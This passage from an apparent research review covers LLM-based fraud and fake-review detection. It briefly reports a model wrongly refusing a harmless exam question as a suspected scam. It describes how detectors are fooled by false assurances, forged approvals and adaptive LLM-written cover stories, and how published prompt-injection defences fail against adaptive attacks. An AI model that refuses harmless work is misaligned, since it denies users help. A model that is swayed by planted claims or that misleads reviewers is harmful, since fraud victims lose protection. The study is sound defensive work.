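FraudShield labels groups of phrases in a message by the tactic they suggest. Suppose one group contains "SMS code" and the longer phrase "SMS code now". The LLM scores them 9 and 7 as requests for sensitive data, and also gives the longer one a 6 for time pressure. The averages are 8 for sensitive data and 6 for time pressure, so FraudShield labels the group a request for sensitive data. If no average reached 5, it would leave the phrases unmarked. The final model receives the message with the marked phrases in tags that name the tactic, plus the strongest reason for each tactic.

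The researchers tested this on Fraud-R1, the collection of persistent scams. The table shows how often models acting as a user's assistant recognised the fraud in the first message.

| Model | All scams, no defence | All scams, FraudShield | Fake job offers, no defence | Fake job offers, FraudShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70.7% | 93.0% | 4.0% | 76.0% |
| o3-mini | 65.6% | 88.8% | 1.3% | 69.3% |
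| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 89.5% | 3.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.4% | 85.7% | 2.0% | 64.7% |

Three general safety prompts, which ask a model to behave responsibly or put safety first, lowered the overall rate in 10 of 12 comparisons. The prompts were designed to stop a model from producing harmful text, which is a different problem from recognising a scam.

FraudShield's gains are probably smaller than they look. GPT-4o judged the replies and was instructed to count a reply as a success if it used a word such as "suspicious" or "risk". FraudShield's prompt includes a warning that the marked points may bring risks, so a reply that merely repeated this wording could count as a success even if the model understood the message no better.

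The test also can't show how often FraudShield would flag honest messages. Xu and colleagues used 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions as harmless text, and accuracy stayed about the same. But exam questions seldom resemble scams the way genuine bank notices and job offers do. Even so, some caused problems when the researchers removed the score threshold. The model treated one question, which quoted a 1786 petition by wool workers in Leeds, as a suspected scam and refused to answer it.

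Highlighting may also help people. In a study with 200 participants, 97% of those who saw scam messages with highlighting recognised them as scams, compared with 76% of those who saw the same messages without it. All the messages were scams, so the study can't show whether highlighting would also make people distrust honest messages.

Naming the tactic seems to matter more than drawing attention to the phrase. Llama recognised 79.8% of the scams without tags, 79.9% with the phrases in bold, and 89.5% with named tags. Named tags could help with false assurances, because FraudShield can mark them as claims of credibility. They would help less against a rewriting attack that removes the urgency and the odd details, since little would be left to mark. FraudShield would also give an honest parent who promises honest reviews the same tag as tidyhome_84.

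### Narrow questions and arguments for both sides

Narrow questions help when the answer is a fact that reassuring text can't change. A page that asks for a password still does even if it claims to be a training exercise. Cloudflare, for example, recommends asking whether a script is phishing rather than whether it is abusive, but gives no figures. In Koide and colleagues' test on 40 attacked pages, Llama 4 failed on 10 (25%) when asked whether the page requested login details and on one (2.5%) when asked which brand it showed.

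These questions also limit the effect of padding, because adding harmless text doesn't remove a password request. They don't help if rewriting has removed the fact being checked, and a phisher can still disrupt the answer by putting a command in the text. A site needs enough questions to cover the kinds of fraud it expects.

Asking models to argue both sides can help the suspect. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested a system in which one GPT-4o agent looks for security flaws, another defends the code, and a review board decides. False comments in the code fooled this system in all 105 cases where it had originally found the flaw, making it the most vulnerable of the four systems they tested. In 70% of the cases, the comment convinced the agent looking for flaws. In the rest, that agent objected, but the defender used the comment as an argument and the board accepted it.

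The attacker could make many attempts in each case, so an ordinary false assurance would probably succeed less often. Still, one agent in the debate had to defend the suspect, and the suspect had supplied the argument. A debate should work better if the defender may use only evidence the suspect didn't write.

Another instruction is to reason from the evidence before considering any claims. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of code quality in which models accepted false premises unless they did this. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's second instruction used much the same idea but had little success against comments that the attacker kept revising.

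### Training the model

Training can address rewriting, which most prompts and text cleaning can't. Chang and colleagues expanded Scam Shield's training set from 5,000 messages to 20,000 by replacing words with synonyms, deleting words at random and changing the order of sentences.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to some of its grids of weights:

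```
W' = W + B A
```

W is an original grid with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they contain only 131,072 numbers. Correcting two grids in each of the model's 32 layers takes 64 × 131,072 = 8,388,608 numbers by the researchers' count, or about 0.1% of the model. Training so few numbers makes it practical to retrain the model when fraudsters change their style.

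The trained model was much more accurate than the original model on reworded scams. The full system, including the four simple classifiers, caught 97% to 98% of finance, pet and loan scams but only 77% of lottery scams and 73% of romance scams. Romance scams rely on emotional manipulation and often don't mention money, so they contain fewer obvious signs for the model to learn.

The classifiers also save time, because the LLM reads only the messages on which they disagree. The average time per message on a laptop fell from 1.91 seconds to 0.83. But if a scam is reworded so that all four classifiers label it harmless, the trained LLM never receives it.

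Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on FraudShield's output. The trained model recognised 90.7% of the scams without highlighting, about the same as the 89.5% with FraudShield. A site can use highlighting with models it can't train, and the highlights show people which phrases raised suspicion. Training avoids the extra step of marking each message.

Most sites don't train their own models, so they depend on whatever resistance the developer has built in. Developers report some of their tests in system cards, documents they publish alongside new models. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the best result yet on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and a commentary on a later card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes further improvement.

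These results are encouraging for site operators worried about injected commands, but they are indirect evidence about fraud detection. The cards report them under "agentic safety", which concerns models that carry out tasks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic grouped its injection tests with tests of whether coding and computer-use agents would help with malicious requests. A model can ignore commands on a web page and still accept the page's description of itself. GPT-4o mini did much the same in the security log tests, where it mostly ignored plain commands but often accepted forged approvals.

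Newer models may also be harder to mislead with false claims. *Trusting the Tool* cites a test with 100 code samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. Similarly, GPT-6.1-Sol refused every unsupported refund and insurance request. Neither result shows whether training to resist injected commands was the reason.

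## Checking the text against other evidence

Better prompts and training can keep a false claim from misleading a model, but a careful fraudster may leave nothing false or odd in the text. If the suspect controls the text, the verdict should also rest on evidence that is hard for the suspect to change. The table ranks the evidence a shopping site usually has, from easiest to hardest to change.

| Evidence | What changing it takes | Honest people who look the same |
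|---|---|---|
| Profile and reviews | A minute with an LLM | People who write briefly or in clichés |
| Links the account makes itself | A few clicks each | Fans of popular products |
| Links that depend on others | Accomplices or more accounts | Friends, families and clubs |
| Account age | Waiting, or buying an old account | New customers |
| Payments | Money, and cards in several names | Families that share a card |
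| Records kept by a bank, courier or registry | Deceiving that organisation too | People whose records are out of date |

The order can change with the type of fraud. A purchase normally costs the price of the product, but a seller who pays for reviews gets that money back. If tidyhome_84 buys a $40 pan and the seller secretly refunds the price, the purchase costs the two of them only the site's commission and the postage. An old account bought for $20 adds only $2 per review if the owner posts ten reviews before the site closes it.

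Evidence also has to distinguish fraudsters from honest users. Most three-week-old accounts belong to honest new customers, so a recent opening date alone is weak evidence of fraud.

### How CAMERA scores an account

Pan and colleagues designed CAMERA for sites that have no labelled examples of fraud. It uses only text and links, the evidence in the table that is easier to produce, but it compares each account with the others in three ways.

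An LLM first turns the account's text into a list of numbers, h. Three components then each predict what the list should be and subtract the prediction from the real one:

```
graph departure    = h − GCN(h, neighbours' lists)
semantic departure = h − Decoder(Encoder(h))
global departure   = h − MLP(average list of all accounts)
```

The GCN, a simple kind of GNN, blends the account's list with the lists of accounts linked to it, so the graph departure measures how much the account differs from them. The encoder compresses the list and the decoder rebuilds it. Both are trained mostly on honest users' text, so they should rebuild typical text well and unusual text badly. The MLP, a small neural network, predicts a typical list from the average of the whole population.

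A gate then decides how much each departure counts:

```
c = average of the neighbours' lists
(g1, g2, g3) = softmax(Linear(h, c))
new h = h + g1 × graph + g2 × semantic + g3 × global
```

Linear applies trained weights, and softmax turns the three results into positive shares that add up to 1. The gate uses the neighbours because what counts as odd depends on the community. Pan and colleagues suggest that unusual links are better evidence in a group devoted to one topic, and unusual text in a more varied group.

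CAMERA runs these steps twice and scores the account by the length of the final list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers:

```
score = σ(‖h‖)
```

A length is never negative, so σ never gives a score below 0.5. The scores can rank accounts, but they aren't probabilities of fraud.

Suppose tidyhome_84 has the list (0.6, 0.8) and the three departures are (0.4, 0.3), (0, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2), the first of which is the graph departure. With gate weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new list is (0.84, 1.02), its length is 1.32, and the score after one round is 0.79. If the neighbours write exactly like tidyhome_84, the graph departure is zero and the score falls to 0.75. A ring of paid reviewers can therefore make its members look less suspicious by writing similar texts.

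Training has no labels to work with, so it minimises this total:

```
loss = L_expert + α × L_gate + β × L_rare
L_rare = average of −log(1 − score) over all accounts
```

L_expert grows with the squared size of the departures, and L_gate grows when the gate spreads its weight evenly. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms. L_rare pushes down every account's score, including those of fraudsters, as if all accounts were honest. This works only if fraudsters are rare and differ from the main pattern. The components then learn to predict the honest majority well, and other accounts show larger departures.

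A large enough network could in principle learn to predict the fraudsters too, and they would no longer deviate from its predictions. Pan and colleagues enlarged the components on two datasets and report that CAMERA still performed well.

### What each part of CAMERA adds

CAMERA's best AUROC was only 65%, on Reddit. On YelpChi, the only one of the four datasets with labels meant to mark deception, CAMERA scored 62%. These scores are far too low for a site to rely on when closing accounts. Even on Reddit, two older detectors, ADA-GAD (21.8%) and DOMINANT (20.6%), had higher average precision than CAMERA (19.0%).

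The next table shows the AUROC in per cent when Pan and colleagues removed components.

| Components | Reddit | Instagram | AmazonVideo | YelpChi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 65.1 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 61.7 |
| Graph and global | 60.5 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 59.9 |
| Graph and semantic | 60.0 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Global and semantic | 55.7 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 60.3 |
| Graph only | 61.4 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 60.3 |
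| Global only | 54.0 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| Semantic only | 54.4 | 53.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |

The graph component alone did about as well as any pair of components. Adding the other two improved results by 3.7 points on Reddit but by only 0.3 to 1.7 points elsewhere. Some reduced versions varied by several points between runs, so small differences between versions mean little.

The text encoder mattered more than any single component on three of the four datasets. Replacing OpenAI's encoder with the smaller Sentence-BERT lowered performance by 5 points on Instagram, 9 on AmazonVideo and 8 on YelpChi, while removing the most useful component lowered it by 2, 5 and 2 points. CAMERA is therefore a weaker check on the text than its use of links suggests, because even its graph component mostly compares one account's words with those of other accounts.

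The gate also helped, since giving the components equal weight made the results worse overall. On YelpChi, it gave the graph component more weight for luxury restaurants and the semantic component more weight for beer gardens. Pan and colleagues' explanation, that reputation is important for luxury restaurants and subjective opinion for beer gardens, is plausible but untested.

### Training on known fraud

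A site with labelled cases can train a model to recognize which combinations of text and links indicate fraud. Three recent systems use an LLM for this in different ways.

FLAG (2025) uses an LLM to identify what fraudulent texts have in common and how they differ from normal ones. A GNN then combines these findings with the links in the graph. *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026), which presents a competing system, criticises FLAG for using a fixed form of analysis and for training the LLM and the GNN separately. Separate training takes less compute, but the GNN's errors can't be used to adjust what the LLM looks for.

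In DGP, Li and colleagues' system, the LLM gives the verdict after receiving the suspect's full text but only short summaries of the neighbours. In the Yelp data, a review's neighbours are other reviews by the same user, reviews that gave the same product the same rating, and reviews of that product from the same month. For each kind of link, DGP keeps the neighbours most similar to the suspect and condenses their text to about ten tokens. It averages any numbers, so three neighbours with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 stars become "1.7".

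Li and colleagues keep the summaries short because neighbours can bury a suspect's text even if the suspect adds no padding. They calculate the share of the prompt that relates to fraud as

```
r = (L + p × m × n) / (L + m × n)
```

where L is the number of tokens in the fraudulent text, n is the number of neighbours, m is the tokens per neighbour, and p is the share of neighbours that are fraudulent. Take a 100-token review with 133 neighbours of the same length, a tenth of them fraudulent. Then r = (100 + 1,330) / (100 + 13,300), or 11%. With three ten-token summaries instead, it is 103 / 130, or 79%. Real models don't give every token equal attention, so this is only a rough guide. In tests with different summary lengths, ten tokens generally worked best, and both 5 and 80 did worse.

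DGP trains Qwen3 8B to answer "Yes" or "No" and converts the model's scores for the two words into a probability:

```
P(fraud) = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)
```

With scores of −2.9 for "Yes" and −5.0 for "No", the probability of fraud is 89%.

Li and colleagues compared DGP with FLAG, with the same LLM trained on the suspect's text alone, and with ConsisGAD, a GNN detector without an LLM. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

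| System | Yelp | AmazonVideo | Online shops | Local services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, suspect's text only | 71.2 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| FLAG | 74.0 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 95.1 |
| ConsisGAD | 82.1 | 74.1 | 77.1 | 97.0 |
| DGP | 84.3 | 77.3 | 82.7 | 98.0 |

On Yelp, DGP beat the text-only LLM by 13 points, and ConsisGAD, which uses no LLM, beat it by 11, so the links and ratings probably account for most of the gain. Labels helped even more than links did. The text-only LLM scored well above CAMERA on both public datasets, although the two papers didn't use identical tests. However, the Yelp labels come from Yelp's own filter, which may itself use links.

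MLED, by Huang and colleagues, is the system in which GPT-4 describes fraudulent and honest reviews without reading a suspect's text. GPT-4 also describes each kind of link, and MLED learns how much of each description to add to an account's own features:

```
final list = own features + w1 × (fraud and honesty) + w2 × (kinds of link)
```

Huang and colleagues added MLED to six existing detectors and tested each on four datasets, including a network of financial transactions. AUROC rose in all 24 comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.8 points. But GPT-4 writes the same descriptions for every account, so they contain no evidence about tidyhome_84. The researchers didn't report a test with irrelevant descriptions, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from GPT-4's knowledge of fraud or just from the extra trainable numbers.

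### Looking up trusted records

None of these systems checks whether a statement in the text is true. To do that, a site needs retrieval, which means looking up information from outside the text and adding it to the prompt. If tidyhome_84 claims in their profile to belong to the site's product-testing programme, the site can check its own list of members. The LLM can then compare the claim with a fact instead of judging whether it sounds plausible.

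The material a system retrieves makes a big difference. Xu and colleagues, who built the benchmark with fluent but off-topic texts, had an LLM read four research papers and condense them into guidelines for finding anomalies. The guidelines helped DeepSeek V3 considerably with odd patterns of links but only slightly with odd text. They are the same for every case, so they can't be used to check a suspect's claims.

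Similar past cases provide more specific evidence. In Chan and Chan's experiment, looking up confirmed scams and company policies sharply reduced false alarms. But systems usually find similar cases by comparing texts, so suspects can influence which cases are found by choosing what they write. If a paid reviewer imitates honest customers, the system will retrieve honest reviews, which may make the paid one look even more innocent.

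The safest lookups use a key that the suspect can't choose freely, such as the account number in the site's payment system. InjectDefuser does this only partly, because its list of genuine domains comes from outside the page, but the system searches it using a brand name that the phisher wrote. Trusted records can also contain untrusted text. A bank vouches for the amount and date of a transfer, but the customer wrote the description. A missing record doesn't prove that someone lied, since a membership list, for example, may be a month old.

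The way link records are presented to the LLM also matters. Xu and colleagues gave LLMs either the texts around a node or a written description of its links. The table compares the AUROC of DeepSeek V3, the best LLM in each test, with that of the best GNN on two networks of scientific papers.

| Planted anomaly | Cora, LLM | Cora, GNN | PubMed, LLM | PubMed, GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual links | 84.2% | 98.5% | 59.3% | 90.6% |
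| Off-topic text | 96.6% | 68.8% | 88.5%* | 64.7% |

*Qwen3 14B did slightly better here, with 89.2%.

GPT-4o mini scored 34.7% on Cora's unusual links, well below the score expected from guessing. A site shouldn't expect an LLM to find a ring of reviewers in a long list of links. Ordinary software can count the shared shops and opening dates and give the LLM the result in one sentence.

### Twelve accounts and three shops

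Suppose tidyhome_84 now writes short, varied reviews with mixed ratings. An LLM that reads only the text finds nothing wrong. In the site's experience, about 5% of accounts with such ordinary text belong to paid reviewers.

Then the site checks its logs. Twelve accounts, including tidyhome_84, opened in the same week, and all twelve have reviewed the same three shops. Suppose 20% of paid reviewers belong to a group like this, compared with 0.1% of honest customers:

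```
paid and in such a group:    5% × 20%   = 1.0%
honest and in such a group: 95% × 0.1%  = 0.095%
chance that tidyhome_84 is paid = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.095) = 91%
```

The verdict changes from "nothing suspicious" to "probably paid", although the text is the same. Rewriting the reviews again wouldn't help the owner, because the evidence is in the dates and the choice of shops.

But a genuine local club could look the same. Twelve members of a walking club in a small town might join the site after one meeting and review the town's bakery, café and outdoor shop. They might share an internet address if they signed up in the clubhouse. If 2% of honest customers in small towns belong to such groups, the second line becomes 95% × 2% = 1.9%, and the chance that tidyhome_84 is paid falls to 1.0 / 2.9, or 34%. The result depends heavily on how often honest people form such groups, which a site can learn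 only by investigating some of the groups it finds.

Payment records can help distinguish a paid group from a club. If two cards paid for everything the twelve accounts bought, and this happens in 40% of paid groups but only 1% of clubs, the chance that the accounts are a paid group rises from 34% to 95%. If the members used separate cards, the chance falls only to 24%, because a well-organised paid group can obtain separate cards too. A courier's records of delivery to twelve different homes would be further evidence for a club, as would a club web page older than the accounts, but a sentence about the club in someone's profile would be another unproven claim.

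The site should also treat the twelve accounts as one case, because the pattern is a single piece of evidence about the group, whatever its size. If the site misreads that pattern, twelve honest people lose their accounts.

### When fraudsters change the links too

Fraudsters can fake links as well as text. In the 2024 bot tests, changing whom the bots followed hurt one graph-based detector much more than rewriting their posts did. In the Yelp data, fraudsters get some links without trying, because a paid five-star review is automatically linked to every honest five-star review of the same restaurant.

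Coordinated fraud may also not be rare. In the local services data from Li and colleagues, 2,868 of 12,868 shops (22%) are labelled as fraudulent. Fraud can be even more common in one part of a site. If a new shop has 15 reviews and a ring wrote 12 of them, the three honest customers are the ones who differ from their neighbours, and a detector like CAMERA could give them the higher scores. Counting shared opening dates and shops doesn't have this problem, because a larger ring makes the pattern clearer.

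Two studies from March 2026 tested attacks that change text and links together. Neither used fraud data. The models sorted scientific papers or products by topic, and the attacks were designed to make them choose the wrong topic.

*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on GNNs and on LLMs that received the text and links in a prompt. The table shows the share of items that a standard GNN and DeepSeek V3 classified correctly.

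| What the attack changed | GNN, papers (Cora) | DeepSeek V3, papers (Cora) | GNN, products | DeepSeek V3, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.1% | 71.9% | 87.3% | 77.1% |
| Links only | 78.1% | 67.0% | 84.0% | 75.2% |
| Text only | 80.2% | 25.6% | 86.4% | 60.2% |
| Text and links | 56.0% | 17.0% | 77.6% | 55.8% |

The GNN withstood either change fairly well but not both together. On the papers, it lost 9 points when only the links changed, 7 when only the text changed, and 31 when both did. DeepSeek relied mostly on the text, so changing the links alone had little effect on it. Some of its errors may have been reasonable, because a paper with an altered title may seem to belong to another topic. The attacks barely changed the network's overall statistics, so a site that monitored only those would probably not notice the attacks.

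*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) tested 24 combinations of a language model and a graph neural network (GNN) with altered training data. Changes to links did more damage than changes to text, and combining the two usually did the most. In one combination on PubMed, accuracy was about 93% without an attack, 89% with altered text, 85% with altered links and 77% with both. Better text encoders made the GNNs more resistant to both kinds of attack.

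Ma and colleagues also tested a defence that removes links between items with dissimilar texts. It raised accuracy under attack from 85% to 94%, slightly above the accuracy before the attack, although the gains on two of the other datasets were much smaller. But they tested it only against attacks that changed the links and not the text, and semantic camouflage would get around it.

Losses on a shopping site would probably differ in size from these. Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker who could see the whole network, and some of their attacks changed a fifth or more of its links. A paid reviewer can add links but can't delete the site's record of a shared device. Neither study included payments, account ages or device logs, so their results don't show how well a detector that also used those would withstand an attack.

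## From test results to a working fraud review

Before relying on a detector, a site needs to know two things that an accuracy figure doesn't show: how many honest people the detector will flag, and how well it will work once fraudsters start experimenting.

### 170 bots and 1,274 people

LSABRE, the bot detection system by Orenstein and Birman, was about 86% accurate on equal numbers of bots and people, with a catch rate of about 85% and a false alarm rate of 13%. They call 13% low enough for industrial-scale use, but most real sites have far more people than bots. Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, of which 200 are bots:

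```
bots flagged:    85% × 200   = 170
people flagged:  13% × 9,800 = 1,274
precision (share of flags that are right) = 170 / (170 + 1,274) = 12%
```

On the balanced test, about 87% of LSABRE's flags were right. On a site with 49 people for every bot, a much smaller share of the same detector's flags would be right. Accuracy does not reflect this drop, because LSABRE would still be 87% accurate on this site, while a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

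The next table shows what happens if deceptive text halves the catch rate, or if a more suspicious prompt doubles the false alarms.

| Situation | Bots caught | Bots missed | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 170 | 30 | 1,274 | 12% |
| Catch rate halved | 85 | 115 | 1,274 | 6% |
| False alarms doubled | 170 | 30 | 2,548 | 6% |
| Both | 85 | 115 | 2,548 | 3% |

The two middle rows have the same precision because only the ratio between the catch rate and the false alarm rate matters. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, in which p is the share of cases that are bad:

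```
precision = p × catch rate / (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)
```

The site might not notice an attack that halved the catch rate. The total number of flags would fall by only 6%, from 1,444 to 1,359, because most of the flagged accounts belonged to people. To detect the change, the site would have to investigate a random sample of the accounts it had passed. A sample of 500 would contain about two bots before the attack and seven after it.

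Even a much better detector has low precision when fraud is rare enough. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate web pages and set the threshold so that it caught 90% of the phishing. Its precision was 93.5% when 24% of the pages were phishing, 41.5% when 1% were, and 3.9% when 0.05% were. These figures imply that it flagged only 1% to 2% of legitimate pages in each case. The researchers consider phishing shares of 0.05% to 5% realistic and attribute most of the strong results in published work to higher shares.

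One remedy is to check fewer accounts. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common. If the site ran LSABRE only on 500 accounts linked to trouble in its logs, and 100 of them were bots, it would flag 85 bots and 52 people, for a precision of 62%. But the site would not check the other 100 bots, and the false alarm rate could be higher among people whose accounts already look odd. The paper also recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, since a site rarely knows its own base rate.

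### Letting a model dismiss false alarms

A site with 1,444 flags to review may want an LLM to dismiss the obvious mistakes. Canale (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using security alerts from a simulated technology company. Ordinary software combined weak warning signs into alerts, which covered 39 of 73 attacks and included about 33 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 read each alert and cut the false alarms to 3.3 a day, but it also dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, did so for 17.

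Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. In the revised system, a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. The model could dismiss the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. Canale had also improved the software, which found 127 of 209 attacks. The fixed rule sent 102 of those to analysts. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

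In three new simulations, Gemini 4 missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. The system found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale hadn't used for tuning. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors found staged intrusions only once while raising ten or fewer false alarms a day. These detection rates probably won't hold on a shopping site, but the site could still use the rule. It could let a model clear an account whose only suspicious feature is clichéd writing, and require a person to decide on tidyhome_84 because it shares a device with other suspects.

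### Attackers who can try again

In a fixed test, researchers write the misleading text in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker learns whether each attempt passed and revises the next one. Canale ran both kinds of test on the same models. Fixed strings that resembled instructions changed one of flash-lite's decisions and none of Gemini 4's.

In the adaptive test, another LLM wrote cover stories in the fields an attacker controls. It saw only the verdict, then tried again. Against flash-lite, it succeeded in 22% of cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The successful texts gave false assurances, such as claims that someone had authorised the activity. The attacking LLM succeeded less often against Gemini 4, in 17% of cases on the first attempt and in no others over three more attempts, but each test had fewer than 30 cases.

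Later attempts helped less than the first. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed in 1 − 0.78⁸ = 86% of cases. In some cases, apparently none of the attacker's stories worked. That may not matter to an attacker who can open many accounts, because the easier cases are enough.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) ran an adaptive search on phishing emails, which is closer to fraud review. The search got 13 to 20 of 50 emails past GPT-6 Astra, and 6 or 7 past Jev, a commercial model that returns a decision instead of text. Jev isn't necessarily the safer choice, because it flagged only 62 of 100 phishing emails before any attack. A single fixed text, written to look like the verdict of an earlier check, got 24% of those 62 past Jev. That is a larger share than the adaptive search got past it, which shows that a weak search can make a detector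 look more robust than it is.

Published defences have done badly against stronger attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

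Some of those defences resemble ones for fraud detectors. One put markers around text, and another repeated the operator's instructions after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. InjectDefuser, the phishing defence, also uses markers, and Orenstein and Birman use both methods. Nasr and colleagues also defeated a check that asks the model to repeat a secret phrase, and LSABRE includes a similar check.

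The 90% figure isn't a forecast for fraud review, because the attackers had large computing budgets and sometimes saw a detector's confidence score. A paid reviewer may learn only that an account has closed. Most of the prompt injection tests also tried to make a model carry out a task rather than believe a claim. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. Averaged across defences, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model, and by 11.5 points on another.

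A low attack success rate in a fixed test may also have little to do with the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent.

Neither fraud defence has been tested against an attacker who adapted to it. Koide and colleagues acknowledge this about InjectDefuser, which they built. Orenstein and Birman's abstract refers to "strong adaptive adversarial attacks", but their tests of defences against rewriting used plain rewrites that were not revised after LSABRE gave its verdict.

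Checks in ordinary program code may keep working longer than protections that rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) made more than 20,000 adaptive attempts to extract secrets from models with nine kinds of protection. Every protection that relied on the model eventually failed, while a program that searched the replies for the secrets let none through in 15,000 attempts. A site reviewing fraud can't copy this directly, because a program can recognise a password in a reply but can't tell whether a verdict of "genuine" is true. A program can still enforce rules about the site's own records, such as never automatically clearing an account that shares a device with a banned one.

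### What a fair test reports

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, checked 72 papers on LLMs and security for nine common pitfalls, including unclear model versions and inputs cut short to fit the model. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. A fair test of a fraud detector should report:

- **Results before and after the attack, on the same cases.** Flash-lite had already dismissed 19 of the 46 cases available for Canale's adaptive test without any misleading text. Canale left them out, because counting them would have blamed the attack for ordinary mistakes.
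- **The catch rate and the false alarm rate, separately.** The legitimate cases should include ones that resemble fraud, such as real bank notices and job offers.
- **Refusals and malformed answers, as a separate count.** The attack success rates that Koide and colleagues report combine them with wrong verdicts.
- **Whether the fraud still works.** *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) reports how many altered messages got past moderation together with how many people could still recognise them. Its best single attempt got 83% through with 92% recognition. With three attempts, the figures reached 100% and 86%.
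- **The exact model version, date and settings.** Evertz and colleagues found that different versions of the same model can have significantly different precision and catch rates.
- **What the attacker knew and how many attempts were allowed.** *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends an attacker who knows the defence's rules. It also asks researchers to report how often the system needs a person's approval, since a defence could look safe by passing every hard case to staff.

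Orenstein and Birman's repeat test shows why the model version matters. They suspect that model updates lowered the catch rates, but they ran the experiments on their own computer, where an open model normally changes only if someone replaces its files or the software that runs it. A record of the files and software used in each test would probably have settled whether an update was the cause.

Testers should report a failed search for successful attacks, but not treat it as proof of safety. *RAISED* (2026) does this well. Its automated attacker never received a useful signal to learn from, so the paper doesn't count the failed runs as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

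### Fluent reasons and human reviewers

A human reviewer can catch a model's mistakes, but a well-written reason may make those mistakes harder to see. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw its reasons, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording.

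The model's reasons didn't improve accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often when it gave neutral reasons than when it gave none, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Extremely persuasive wording didn't increase reliance any further.

Deliberately misleading reasons can do more harm. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, showed 1,192 people true and false headlines or trivia, with an AI verdict that was sometimes wrong. Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with a reason. People who did well on a test of careful thinking weren't necessarily protected, but reasons that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing. This doesn't help much in fraud review, where a misleading reason can be logical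 but rest on a false claim, as in "The account belongs to a testing programme, so six reviews for one seller are normal" when the account isn't in any such programme.

Explanations did help in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. They got 72.5% right when they saw an LLM's explanation, compared with 48.5% when they saw only its answer. The model alone got 60% right. Even with explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the model's wrong answers.

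The difference probably depends on whether people can check the AI's explanation. A logic question contains everything needed to check one, but the text of a review doesn't show whether its author was paid. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* supports this. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone.

Professional reviewers may also do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found people relied too much on automated advice and four that didn't. The evidence of overreliance was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. None of these experiments gave fraud reviewers reasons shaped by a suspect's own text, so the size of the effect in fraud review is unknown.

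A site can still use the findings to organize its fraud reviews. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing it. A reviewer could therefore check the payment and device records for tidyhome_84 and write down a verdict before reading the model's reasons. The site could also show the reasons from two separate runs, because *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that visible inconsistencies made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

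### The cost to people wrongly flagged

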